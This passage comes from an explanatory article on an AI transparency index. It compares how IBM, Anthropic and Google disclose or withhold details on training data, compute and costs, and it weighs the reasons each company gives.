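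The differences between companies are somewhat more informative. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the data, compute and other resources behind its model, so secrecy is avoidable. IBM also has a commercial reason to be open, since it sells to businesses and mentions in its advertising that some other models learned from pirated data. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. A rival would gain much less from the details of such a model than from those of GPT-5, so IBM's example doesn't show that OpenAI could be equally open without giving up more to its rivals.

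Some companies told the index why they withheld information. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and kept private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Anthropic didn't mention there the fear of speeding up AI development, which it had given in 2023 as its reason for not publishing such research.

Google gave different reasons for withholding details about training data and compute. It said details about the data could help people poison it by planting harmful or misleading text where a developer will collect it. That is a fair argument against listing particular websites, but not against giving the number of tokens or the share of computer code. On compute, Google said exact figures, combined with the number of parameters and other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer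 the model. The 6ND rule supports the claim about revealing methods to competitors, but it doesn't explain why Google withholds all three of parameters, tokens and compute.

Google doesn't give copyright as a reason for withholding information. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, but a company that kept quiet for this reason would be unlikely to say so in a public report, where the plaintiffs' lawyers could read it.
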